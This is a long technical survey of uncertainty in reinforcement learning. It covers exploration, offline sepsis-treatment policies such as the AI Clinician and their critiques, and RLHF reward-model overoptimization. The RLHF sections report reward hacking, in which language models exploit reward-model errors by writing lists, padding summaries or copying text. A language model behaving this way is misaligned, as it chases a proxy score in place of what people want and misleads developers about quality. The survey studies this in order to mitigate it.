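Two runs of the same reinforcement-learning algorithm can end very differently, because an early lucky find changes all the data the agent collects afterwards. Diaz-Bone and colleagues report averages over five runs, plus or minus one standard error. If the results follow a bell curve, such a range contains the true average only about 63% of the time. Suppose five runs score 60, 70, 75, 80 and 90. The average is 75 and the standard error is 5, so the reported range would be 70 to 80, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 61 to 89.

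Studies in this field commonly use five runs, and some use three. To examine the problem, Agarwal and colleagues ran several published algorithms 100 times on each game of an Atari benchmark in 2021. When they accounted for variation between runs, conclusions that earlier papers had drawn from average scores often looked much less certain. They recommended reporting confidence intervals from a bootstrap over runs, along with the average of the middle half of the scores.

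Five runs can be enough to show a large difference convincingly, such as when one method reaches a goal and another never does, but they are not enough to rank two methods with similar curves. The evidence that DEVOTE explores better than random variation is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much each of its three remedies contributes.

### Hard tasks solved without calibrated bounds

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues introduced in 2019, explores without estimating the uncertainty of any value. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, repeatedly picks one, restores the game to that point and takes random actions from there. On Montezuma's Revenge it averaged more than 43,000 points, about five times RND's score, and more than 650,000 with some knowledge of the game built in.

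The same approach would solve DeepSea. On each try, the agent would pick a saved cell at random, restore the game there and press a random button. It would have at least a 1 in 1,275 chance of picking the furthest diagonal cell it had saved, and then a 1 in 2 chance of moving right, so it would open the chest within about 130,000 tries on average. Random play is hopeless because the agent keeps losing its progress, and the archive prevents that. But the method relies on restoring an earlier state exactly, which is impossible with a patient or a damaged robot. A later version of Go-Explore instead trains a policy to return to saved situations, but it still needs a great deal of simulated practice.

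Large-scale simulation has also replaced careful exploration. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 from 4.9 million games against itself. Its search gives a bonus to moves it has rarely tried, but the bonus is a rule of thumb, not a calibrated bound. Go also suits this approach because every game ends in a win for one side, so even a beginner playing itself gets a useful signal, whereas almost every episode in DeepSea ends without a reward.

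These results count against the claim that hard exploration requires well-calibrated uncertainty. They are weaker evidence about settings where an agent can run only a few trials, which is where calibrated uncertainty should help most in theory. DEVOTE's tests don't resolve this, because they took up to 40 million simulated steps. An agent that can't experiment and must learn only from old records needs pessimism instead.

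### Language models that learn to reason

Developers train language models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty as in DeepSea, since the reward comes only at the end and one early mistake can ruin all the later steps. A model that chose words at random would have almost no chance of solving a mathematics problem, but pretraining on text makes sensible steps much more likely. If a pretrained model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, 64 attempts have a 47% chance of including a correct answer to learn from. For problems the model almost never solves, developers can start with easier problems or give the model a bonus for exploring.

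Several recent bonuses adapt the older ideas:

- *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) applies the LinUCB type of bonus to the model's internal activations, so answers unlike earlier ones get more. It avoids the extra networks that RND would need.
- *Count Counts* (2025) estimates how often the model has been in similar states. It combines the squared uncertainties of the steps before taking a square root, because standard deviations do not add up. It also ignores irrelevant novelty, such as computer code in a mathematics answer when the model has no way to run it.
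- *CDE* (2025) rewards answers that the model itself finds surprising, but limits the bonus to a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward. Without a limit, the model could earn more by writing strange answers than by writing correct ones.

*Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for sets of answers that are accurate as a group and use different strategies. This raised pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, on a range of reasoning benchmarks. A higher pass@k is useful when a program can check the answers and keep a correct one, but it matters less to a user who sees a single answer.

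An exploration bonus does not always help. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model to answer questions by searching for documents. One version earned a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and another could earn an extra 0.1 for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same training batch had found. The version without the bonus gained more new abilities, but the comparison is uneven because a hardware conflict stopped the only run with the bonus at step 700 of 1,000. The bonus may also have added little because the model already tried 40 to 45 different sequences of searches per problem before this training began.

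## Sepsis treatment policies learned from old hospital records

If a game-playing agent overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a poor result and lowers its estimate. A program that learns to treat patients can't experiment on them, so it has to learn from records of treatments doctors have already given. This is called offline or batch reinforcement learning, which *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) defines as learning a policy only from previously collected experience.

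The best-known medical example is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It recommends treatment, unlike a sepsis alarm. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids, and many patients also need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Nobody knows the best doses, and too much of either can do harm.

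### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The team used 17,083 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, the same Boston database that Dusenberry and colleagues used to predict deaths. The method has four steps:

1. Divide each stay into four-hour periods, and describe the patient in each period by 48 variables, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.
2. Sort the periods into 750 groups with similar values, called states.
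3. Divide the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. Count how often each action in each state led to each other state, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times.
4. Set the reward at +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if not. Use the Bellman equation to find the action with the highest value in each state.

The result is a table with one recommended action per state, so the AI Clinician is not a neural network. A year earlier, *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) had used a deep network that works directly with the patient's measurements instead of sorting patients into groups. Both approaches learn from fixed records, so they share most of the problems that critics later found.

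Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of their policy, the AI Clinician, on 79,073 stays in 128 other intensive-care units, using a reward based on survival in hospital. The median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. On average, the policy recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, but it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for the doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

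An average reward of 84.5 means that at most 8% of patients die. But 16.4% of these patients died in hospital, so changing the doses of two common treatments would have had to prevent about half of the deaths. That would be remarkable, since the team notes that attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

### Why the best-looking dose is overrated

Suppose five doses are equally good, and 80% of patients survive whichever one they get. The records contain ten patients for each dose, of whom 7, 8, 8, 7 and 10 survived. An agent that picks the dose with the highest survival rate will choose the fifth and predict that everyone survives. Over many such sets of records, the highest recorded survival rate averages 93%, although the true rate is always 80%. With 1,000 patients per dose, it would average about 81.5%.

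An agent that could treat more patients would soon correct this error, because one in five of them would die. With fixed records, the error remains and spreads to earlier steps, because the Bellman equation calculates each step's value from the highest value at the next step. Each earlier step therefore starts from an inflated value and inflates it further by taking another maximum.

When a policy is learned from old records, uncertainty should count against a treatment rather than in its favor. An optimistic agent tries uncertain actions, and the results correct its mistakes. Applied to old records, the same rule would recommend treatments because doctors had rarely used them, with no new results to correct the mistakes.

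In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and found a state in which patients had mostly normal measurements. The doctors' most common choice in that state, made about a quarter of the time, was no vasopressor and almost no fluid. Of the 161 patients treated this way, 148 (92%) survived. The policy instead recommended a vasopressor and 848 ml of fluid, which doctors had chosen only six times. All six patients survived, but this would happen 61% of the time if the true survival rate were also 92%.

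One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and restarting both treatments would probably have increased her risk of fluid in the lungs. The problem also occurred in other states. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had chosen it about 6 times per state, compared with about 155 times for their most common action. Their most common action included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, but the policy recommended a vasopressor in 87 of them.

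Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, who developed the AI Clinician, had replied to other critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They wrote that the system does not suggest decisions that doctors almost never made, because in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time. But in the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen it 5% of the time or less. The minimum of five cases did not exclude the treatment with six patients either.

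### Seventeen patients out of 17,000

Estimating a policy's value from records of what doctors did is called off-policy evaluation. The usual method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to follow the policy. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

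V = (1/N) Σ wₙRₙ, where wₙ = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

N is the number of patients and Rₙ is the total reward for patient n. The new policy takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), and doctors take it with probability b(a | s). The product runs over all the decisions made for patient n.

Suppose each patient needs ten decisions, and doctors chose the policy's action half the time. Each match multiplies the patient's weight by 1/0.5, or 2, and a single mismatch makes it zero. A patient whose doctors matched the policy on all ten decisions has a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Only about 17 of 17,000 patients would have a nonzero weight.

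If 14 of the 17 survived, the estimated survival rate is 82%, with a Wilson 95% interval of 59% to 94%. An interval based on all 17,000 patients would be about one percentage point wide. About 81% of the patients in the Boston data survived under their doctors' care, which is within the wider interval, so we can't tell whether the policy would raise or lower survival. The Boston records averaged about 14 steps, and with 14 decisions only about one patient would be left.

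The basic formula can also give impossible answers. If 22 patients matched and 19 of them survived, it would estimate a survival rate of 19 × 1,024 / 17,000, or 114%. The AI Clinician's developers used a weighted version that divides by the sum of the weights instead of N, which would give 19/22, or 86%. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but adds some bias, and the estimate still depends on only 22 patients.

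They also softened the policy so that it took the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions the remaining 1%. No patient's weight is then exactly zero, but this adds almost no information. In the example, if doctors always chose the same alternative in the half of cases where they departed from the policy, a single departure would make a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller. The 166 or so patients with one departure would together have less than a tenth of the weight of one patient whose treatment followed the policy throughout.

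The published estimate looks much more precise than this. In a bootstrap of the outside data, the middle half of the estimates for the AI Clinician lay between 84.3 and 87.7. But a bootstrap can't produce outcomes that none of the few matching patients had, and it has the same weakness with small sets of test scans. The developers acknowledge that their interval may be biased.

Policies closer to ordinary practice are easier to evaluate. If doctors chose the policy's action 90% of the time, about 5,900 of the 17,000 patients would have received the treatment it recommends at all ten decisions. But such a policy would change only one decision in ten.

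### What the critics found

Gottesman and colleagues trained a similar policy on MIMIC-III and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero, and these patients stayed an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 across all patients. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients. The estimates for the learned policy, the doctors, random treatment and no treatment were too uncertain to rank reliably, and no treatment scored highest under one method.

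A policy of giving no treatment scored well because the only patients whose records matched it were those who needed no fluids or vasopressors. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes a related failure. Doctors rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so evaluating a policy that always withholds it gives almost no weight to the patients who died, and the estimated value comes out too high. For this reason, the paper does not use statistical off-policy evaluation for its own sepsis policy.

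Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out that the AI Clinician's results had the same problem. In most of the 500 versions its developers built, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Jeter and colleagues also built their own version from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. It recommended no treatment for one patient while the patient's blood pressure stayed below the recommended level for hours.

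In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the AI Clinician's estimate does not, because it gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model on a fraction of the patients, and that one patient proves nothing. They also stressed that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and nowhere near ready for clinical use. The objections about the single patient and the different model are fair, but the estimated benefit is still unsupported, because a method that ranks withholding treatment above doctors' decisions can't show that another policy is better than doctors.

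The low mortality among patients who received the recommended doses is also weak evidence for a learned policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their learned policy, a random policy and a policy of no treatment. In all three plots, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. Most recommended doses were small, and the patients who received large doses were sicker to begin with.

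This is an example of confounding, in which something that affects the doctor's choice also affects the outcome. The next table shows 1,000 invented patients who look the same in the records. Half are sicker in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but do not record, and doctors treat these patients more often.

| | Sicker patients surviving | Other patients surviving | All patients surviving |
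|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 280 of 400 (70%) | 95 of 100 (95%) | 375 of 500 (75%) |
| Not treated | 60 of 100 (60%) | 360 of 400 (90%) | 420 of 500 (84%) |

Treatment helps both kinds of patient, but in the combined records it seems to reduce survival by 9 percentage points. With a million patients, the confidence interval would be very narrow but still centred on the wrong answer. Gottesman and colleagues saw learned policies recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. They attribute this to the fact that such patients often died despite aggressive treatment, and to a lack of records of such patients going untreated.

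The learned policy also depends on how patients are grouped. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states five times from different random starts, policies from the four later runs matched the first on only 26% of treatments. Dusenberry and colleagues found the same kind of instability in predicted risks, but here it changes the recommended dose.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that learning from records is most reliable for refining existing practice and less so for discovering new treatments. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician co-wrote the paper, so the two sides agree on more than the exchange with Jeter and colleagues suggests.

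### Choosing by the lower end

Pessimism addresses overestimation by choosing the action whose value interval has the highest lower end. For the state that Ji and colleagues examined, the Wilson intervals are:

| Treatment | Survived | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no fluid, no vasopressor | 148 of 161 | 92% | 87% to 95% |
| 848 ml of fluid and a vasopressor | 6 of 6 | 100% | 61% to 100% |

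An optimistic rule and a rule that uses the observed rate would both pick the second treatment. The pessimistic rule picks the first, because 87% is higher than 61%.

The rule comes with a guarantee. Let m(a) be the estimated value of action a, and suppose its true value μ(a) lies within b(a) of the estimate. If a* is the best action and â is the one with the highest m − b, then

μ(â) ≥ m(â) − b(â) ≥ m(a*) − b(a*) ≥ μ(a*) − 2b(a*)

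The chosen treatment is worth at least the lower end of its interval. Because the rule picks the treatment with the highest lower end, this value is at least as high as the lower end for the best treatment, a*, which is at most 2b(a*) below that treatment's true value. The possible loss therefore depends only on how well the records cover the best treatment. If its estimate is within 4 points of the truth, the chosen treatment is at most 8 points worse, however many rarely used treatments the records contain.

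Jin, Yang and Wang extended this to sequences of decisions in 2021. Their method subtracts a penalty b(s, a) at every step of the Bellman equation. If the penalties are large enough to cover the estimation errors in every state, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

2 × Σ E*[b(sₜ, aₜ)]

where E* is the average over the situations and actions that the best policy would lead to. The records only need to cover those, and not every possible treatment. If the best policy uses doses that doctors never tried, the bound is too large to be useful.

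A table of states has a count for every action, but a neural network does not, so it needs another way to penalize unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term to the training loss:

α × [log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, d)]

The sum runs over all actions, d is the dose the doctor gave, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The term is large when the network assigns another dose a much higher value than the doctor's. If the doctor's dose has a value of 1 and the only alternative has a value of 3, the bracket is 2.1. Lowering the alternative's value to 0 reduces the bracket to 0.3. Training therefore lowers high values that the records do not support.

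Another approach is to train an ensemble of value networks and use the lowest prediction, or the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation. Suppose five networks predict survival rates of 62%, 78%, 88%, 94% and 98% for a rare dose, and 79% to 83% for a common one. The rare dose has the higher average, 84% against 81%, but the common dose has the higher minimum, so using the lowest prediction favors the common dose. The approach fails if the networks all predict similar wrong values, as the ensembles in Diaz-Bone and colleagues' tests did in gaps between data points.

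Pessimism does not correct confounding. In the hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, both choices have hundreds of records, so both intervals are narrow. The pessimistic rule would still withhold a treatment that helps everyone. Pessimism makes a policy safer where records are scarce, but only if the records contain the information doctors used to make their decisions.

### SAFER and the meaning of its guarantee

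Shen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, take a different approach, in which a network predicts the doctor's next treatment from the patient's measurements and clinical notes. It chooses among the same kind of 25 dose combinations as the AI Clinician. For patients who survived, the team assumes that the doctor's treatment is a reliable example to learn from. For those who died, the treatment may have been right or wrong. SAFER decides which recommendations to release as follows:

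1. Train one network on all patients and a second, which uses the first one's internal features, on survivors only.
2. Measure how far the two networks' probabilities differ for each patient. If the difference exceeds a chosen limit, count the recommendation as unreliable.
3. Train a simpler model to predict this difference from the patient's record.
4. For each new patient, calculate a conformal p-value, roughly the share of held-out patients whose recommendations were unreliable but whose predicted difference was at least as low. A small p-value suggests that the recommendation is reliable.
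5. Sort the p-values and release the recommendations that pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the share of false findings.

With five patients and a permitted share of 10%, the procedure compares the sorted p-values with 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60, it releases the first three recommendations. On average, at most 10% of released recommendations should be unreliable.

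A recommendation counts as "unreliable" here when two networks disagree, so a dangerous dose that both networks recommend counts as reliable. A hospital could also run both networks on a new patient and measure their disagreement directly, so it is unclear what the statistical guarantee adds. At the strictest limit tested, the procedure released almost none of the reliable recommendations until the permitted share of unreliable ones reached about 70%.

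Conformal selection can control real errors when someone can measure them. He, Ai and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same procedure in *SafeImpute* to fill in missing laboratory results, and count an imputed value as wrong if it differs too much from the measured one. Nobody can check a treatment choice this way, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient on another dose.

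Among survivors in MIMIC-III, the doctor's treatment was one of SAFER's top three choices about 85% of the time. This shows that SAFER can imitate doctors but not that it improves on them. Shen and colleagues also estimate from old records that following SAFER's recommendations would cut mortality by 39% in MIMIC-III and 46% in a newer version of the database. Like the AI Clinician's estimate, these figures are implausibly large, and the conformal guarantee does not cover them.

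Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues (2025) write in *APRIL* that standard methods still can't reliably estimate the value of actions that are rare in the records. They build on a proposal to add predicted outcomes for treatments that patients did not receive. This can help if the predictions are good, but it can also narrow the uncertainty interval without data from any more patients.

### Smaller decisions and tests with doctors

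A policy with a narrower task is more likely to have enough matching patients in the records. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* describes one that recommends when to add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, for patients whose blood pressure remains too low. Researchers trained it on more than 3,500 patients and tested it on the records of nearly 11,000 others. It often recommended starting vasopressin earlier than doctors did. Patients whose treatment matched its advice had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81), while those who started earlier than advised did worse.

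This effect is more believable than a halving of mortality, and the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. But doctors chose who received the drug and when, so unrecorded differences could explain some or all of the benefit.

Other researchers have tested how doctors respond to such advice. In a simulated intensive-care unit, clinicians prescribed fluids and vasopressors before and after seeing AI recommendations, some of them deliberately unsafe. The clinical team would have stopped most of the unsafe ones. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), critical care physicians chose from a grid of treatments that experts had rated for quality. These experiments can show whether advice improves doctors' choices by expert standards, but not whether more patients survive.

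No randomized trial of a learned dosing policy for sepsis appears to have reported results by early December 2026. If the AI Clinician cut hospital mortality from 16% to 8%, a trial with about 260 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a more plausible fall to 14% would take about 5,000 patients in each group.

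## Language models trained against an uncertain reward model

The AI Clinician's developers could take their reward from the records, which showed whether each patient had survived. Most answers a language model writes have no recorded outcome. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare some answers, train a second network, the reward model, to predict those comparisons, and use its score as the reward. The language model can generate millions of new answers during training, but people have compared only a small sample, so the reward for nearly all of them is an estimate.

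### How the training works

1. Developers train a pretrained language model to imitate good sample answers.
2. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one.
3. Developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty as the model moves away from its starting point.

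The reward model learns from the comparisons through a formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the predicted probability is 73%, and if A scores 3 points more, it is 95%. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler alternative to step 4 that leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

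### True quality rises, then falls

As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising, but the true quality of the answers often peaks and then falls. This is called overoptimization. Suppose people compared answers of up to a page and usually preferred the longer one. The reward model may learn that longer is always better, and training then produces five-page answers that score highly but people don't want to read.

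Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with GPT-3 models. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model took their place. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model. Two curves fitted the gold score:

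best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from their starting values. The numbers α and β describe the initial rise and the later decline, and depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.0 with about 150 answers per prompt and falls to 0.66 with 60,000. The team chose the best-of-n curve using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000.

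Random errors in the scores explain only part of this. Choosing the highest score favors answers that the proxy overrates, just as choosing the best-looking dose in the sepsis records favored doses that looked good by luck. If the errors and the true quality follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of every gain in score is real, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, for which its score no longer tracks quality.

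More comparisons and larger proxies helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models did not overoptimize more. The penalty for moving away from the starting model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments gave no explicit law for the number of comparisons, which a developer would need to decide how many to buy. It also cites evidence of the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons, without a reward model.

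### A lower bound from several reward models

An ensemble of reward models can reveal some of the unreliable scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The last two are forms of pessimism, the rule that favored well-documented treatments in the sepsis records. The table shows five invented scores for each of two answers, with λ = 0.5.

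| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 2.4, 2.8 |
| Mean | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 1.04 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.09 | 0.88 |

The other two rules favor A, but the mean favors B because two of the five reward models rate it very highly. If those two models are wrong, training on the mean would teach the language model to write more answers like B.

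Taking the minimum or variance of the five reward models' scores works only if the scores share a common zero point. The comparisons determine only differences between scores, so one model could add 5 points to every answer to a prompt and still make the same predictions. That model would then have no effect on the minimum, and the variance would be large even if all five models ranked the answers the same way. Developers can prevent this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps each pair's scores centred on zero.

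Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and five proxy models with 44 million each. In one version they reversed 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty showed no overoptimization with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, but scoring them by the mean did when labels were noisy.

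With reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the quality of the answers.

### Errors that every reward model shares

The five proxies started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much this matters, using human comparisons instead of a gold model's labels. They pretrained five networks from different random seeds and made five reward models from each, giving 25 for each task and network size.

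On familiar data the 25 models were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and helpful dialogue. Models that shared pretraining agreed more often, including when they were wrong. An ensemble therefore worked better when its members had different pretraining. For summaries chosen by best-of-n, the largest reward models produced these results, as judged by a still larger one:

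| Reward used to choose the summary | Preferred to the starting model's summary |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Even the more varied ensembles did not stop reward hacking, in which training raises the score by exploiting the reward model's errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the answers were lists. Lists made up only 8% of answers in the human comparisons, and were no more common among preferred answers than rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the team trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. In each case, all the reward models made the same mistake.

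Pessimism can't correct a mistake that all the models share. Suppose the five models in the earlier example gave a third answer scores of 1.9 to 2.1 because it was a list, although its true quality was only 0.5. All three rules would choose it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but training converges on whatever bias the members share.

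This probably explains why the choice of rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments than in Coste and colleagues'. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did about as well as any alternative, and that the minimum did worse. Their results deserve more weight because people made the comparisons, and the reward models may all make the same errors in predicting people's preferences. They also found more reward hacking when they evaluated the results with a language model that had not been trained on the same comparisons. A developer who checks the results with a reward model trained on the same data may therefore miss some of the reward hacking.

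### Uncertainty-aware reward models since 2025

Training five large reward models takes a lot of compute, so recent methods try to get an uncertainty estimate from one. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four approaches: an ensemble of small output networks on top of one language model, an ensemble of lightweight adjustments to all its layers, Monte Carlo dropout, and a Bayesian final layer. No method was best on every dataset and model size, and the choice of method mattered less than the starting network. Methods that left the language model frozen improved greatly when that model had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Larger networks brought diminishing returns, which the team attributes to overconfidence. The team did not test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better language models after reinforcement learning.

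Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* using GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. In one example, a user asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8.0, but a long, repetitive one wrongly scores 20.0, which raises the average of the four answers to 9.0. After rescaling, the good answer gets −0.15 and the bad one +1.66, so training discourages the good answer.

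The reward model outputs a range of possible scores instead of a single score, and conformal prediction adjusts that range using held-out ratings. Answers with wide ranges count for less in training. On three preference datasets, this reduced reward hacking and produced better answers than ordinary GRPO. However, training makes the language model's answers less like the held-out ones, so the coverage guarantee weakens where overoptimization begins, much as the prostate system's guarantee did on a new scanner.

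Best-of-n sampling can also penalize uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty estimate from each answer's score, so an unusual answer needs a higher original score to be chosen. However, according to *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data showed more reward hacking when they later trained on new answers.

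Developers can get the human judgements that these methods all lack by collecting new comparisons during training, on the kinds of answers the model has started to write. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score if α and β stay the same in every round. Uncertainty estimates can help pick the answers most worth showing to people. This seems a better use for them than a penalty alone, although it would still miss errors that all the reward models share.

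### What happens to the model's own confidence

Training on rewards can also harm a language model's calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this stage and less so afterward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained and tuned versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, so the loss of calibration did not come from a loss of knowledge.

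Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down the cause by testing versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The model was fairly well calibrated after being tuned to imitate sample answers, but not after further training on preference comparisons.

Suppose that, given the evidence, one answer has a 60% chance of being correct and another has a 40% chance. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when the model assigns them those same probabilities. If the model is instead trained on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, giving the two answers in 60/40 proportions yields an average reward of 0.52, while always giving the likelier answer yields 0.60. Training on this reward therefore pushes the probability of the likelier answer towards 100%.

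Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward. Their model writes an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns only 0.20. With honest confidence, the average reward is the square of the chance of being correct, so the likeliest answer is always the best choice.

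The first term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 would receive a perfect score. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss would also fail. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct, given with 60% confidence, would then get an average reward of −0.07, while a nonsense answer with a confidence of 0 would get 0.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. They then tested the model on those questions and on six other question sets.

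| Training | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Same, with a separate network to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Reward for correct answers and calibration | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The pretrained model's ECE of 53 is consistent with the good calibration that OpenAI and Nakkiran and colleagues found in pretrained models, because those studies measured the probabilities or frequencies of answers, while Damani and colleagues asked the model to write down its confidence as a number.

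The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. It also made confidence more useful for deciding which answers to check, raising the AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.69. Asking the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty helped far less, cutting its ECE only from 37 to 34 points. But the model trained with the new reward still had a large calibration error of 21 points on unfamiliar questions, and it sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

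Commercial reasoning models have also become better calibrated, but unevenly. The data company Scale tested several OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. The average stated confidence of o1, from December 2024, was 93%, but it got only 8.0% of the questions right. Its successor o3 averaged 55% confidence and got 20.3% right, while the smaller o4-mini averaged 77% and got 18.1% right. In 2026, Michael and colleagues tested newer models on easier questions and found that they were still overconfident on average.

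### Medical questions

How closely a language model's confidence matches its accuracy on medical questions depends heavily on the model and the task. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93% of the time on US medical licensing questions where it gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

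Developers can also repair calibration after tuning. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a pretrained model's confidence to adjust a tuned model's confidence, without needing the correct answers. On medical entrance exam questions, this cut the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter model, tuned on sample answers and preferences, from 25.2% to 5.4%.

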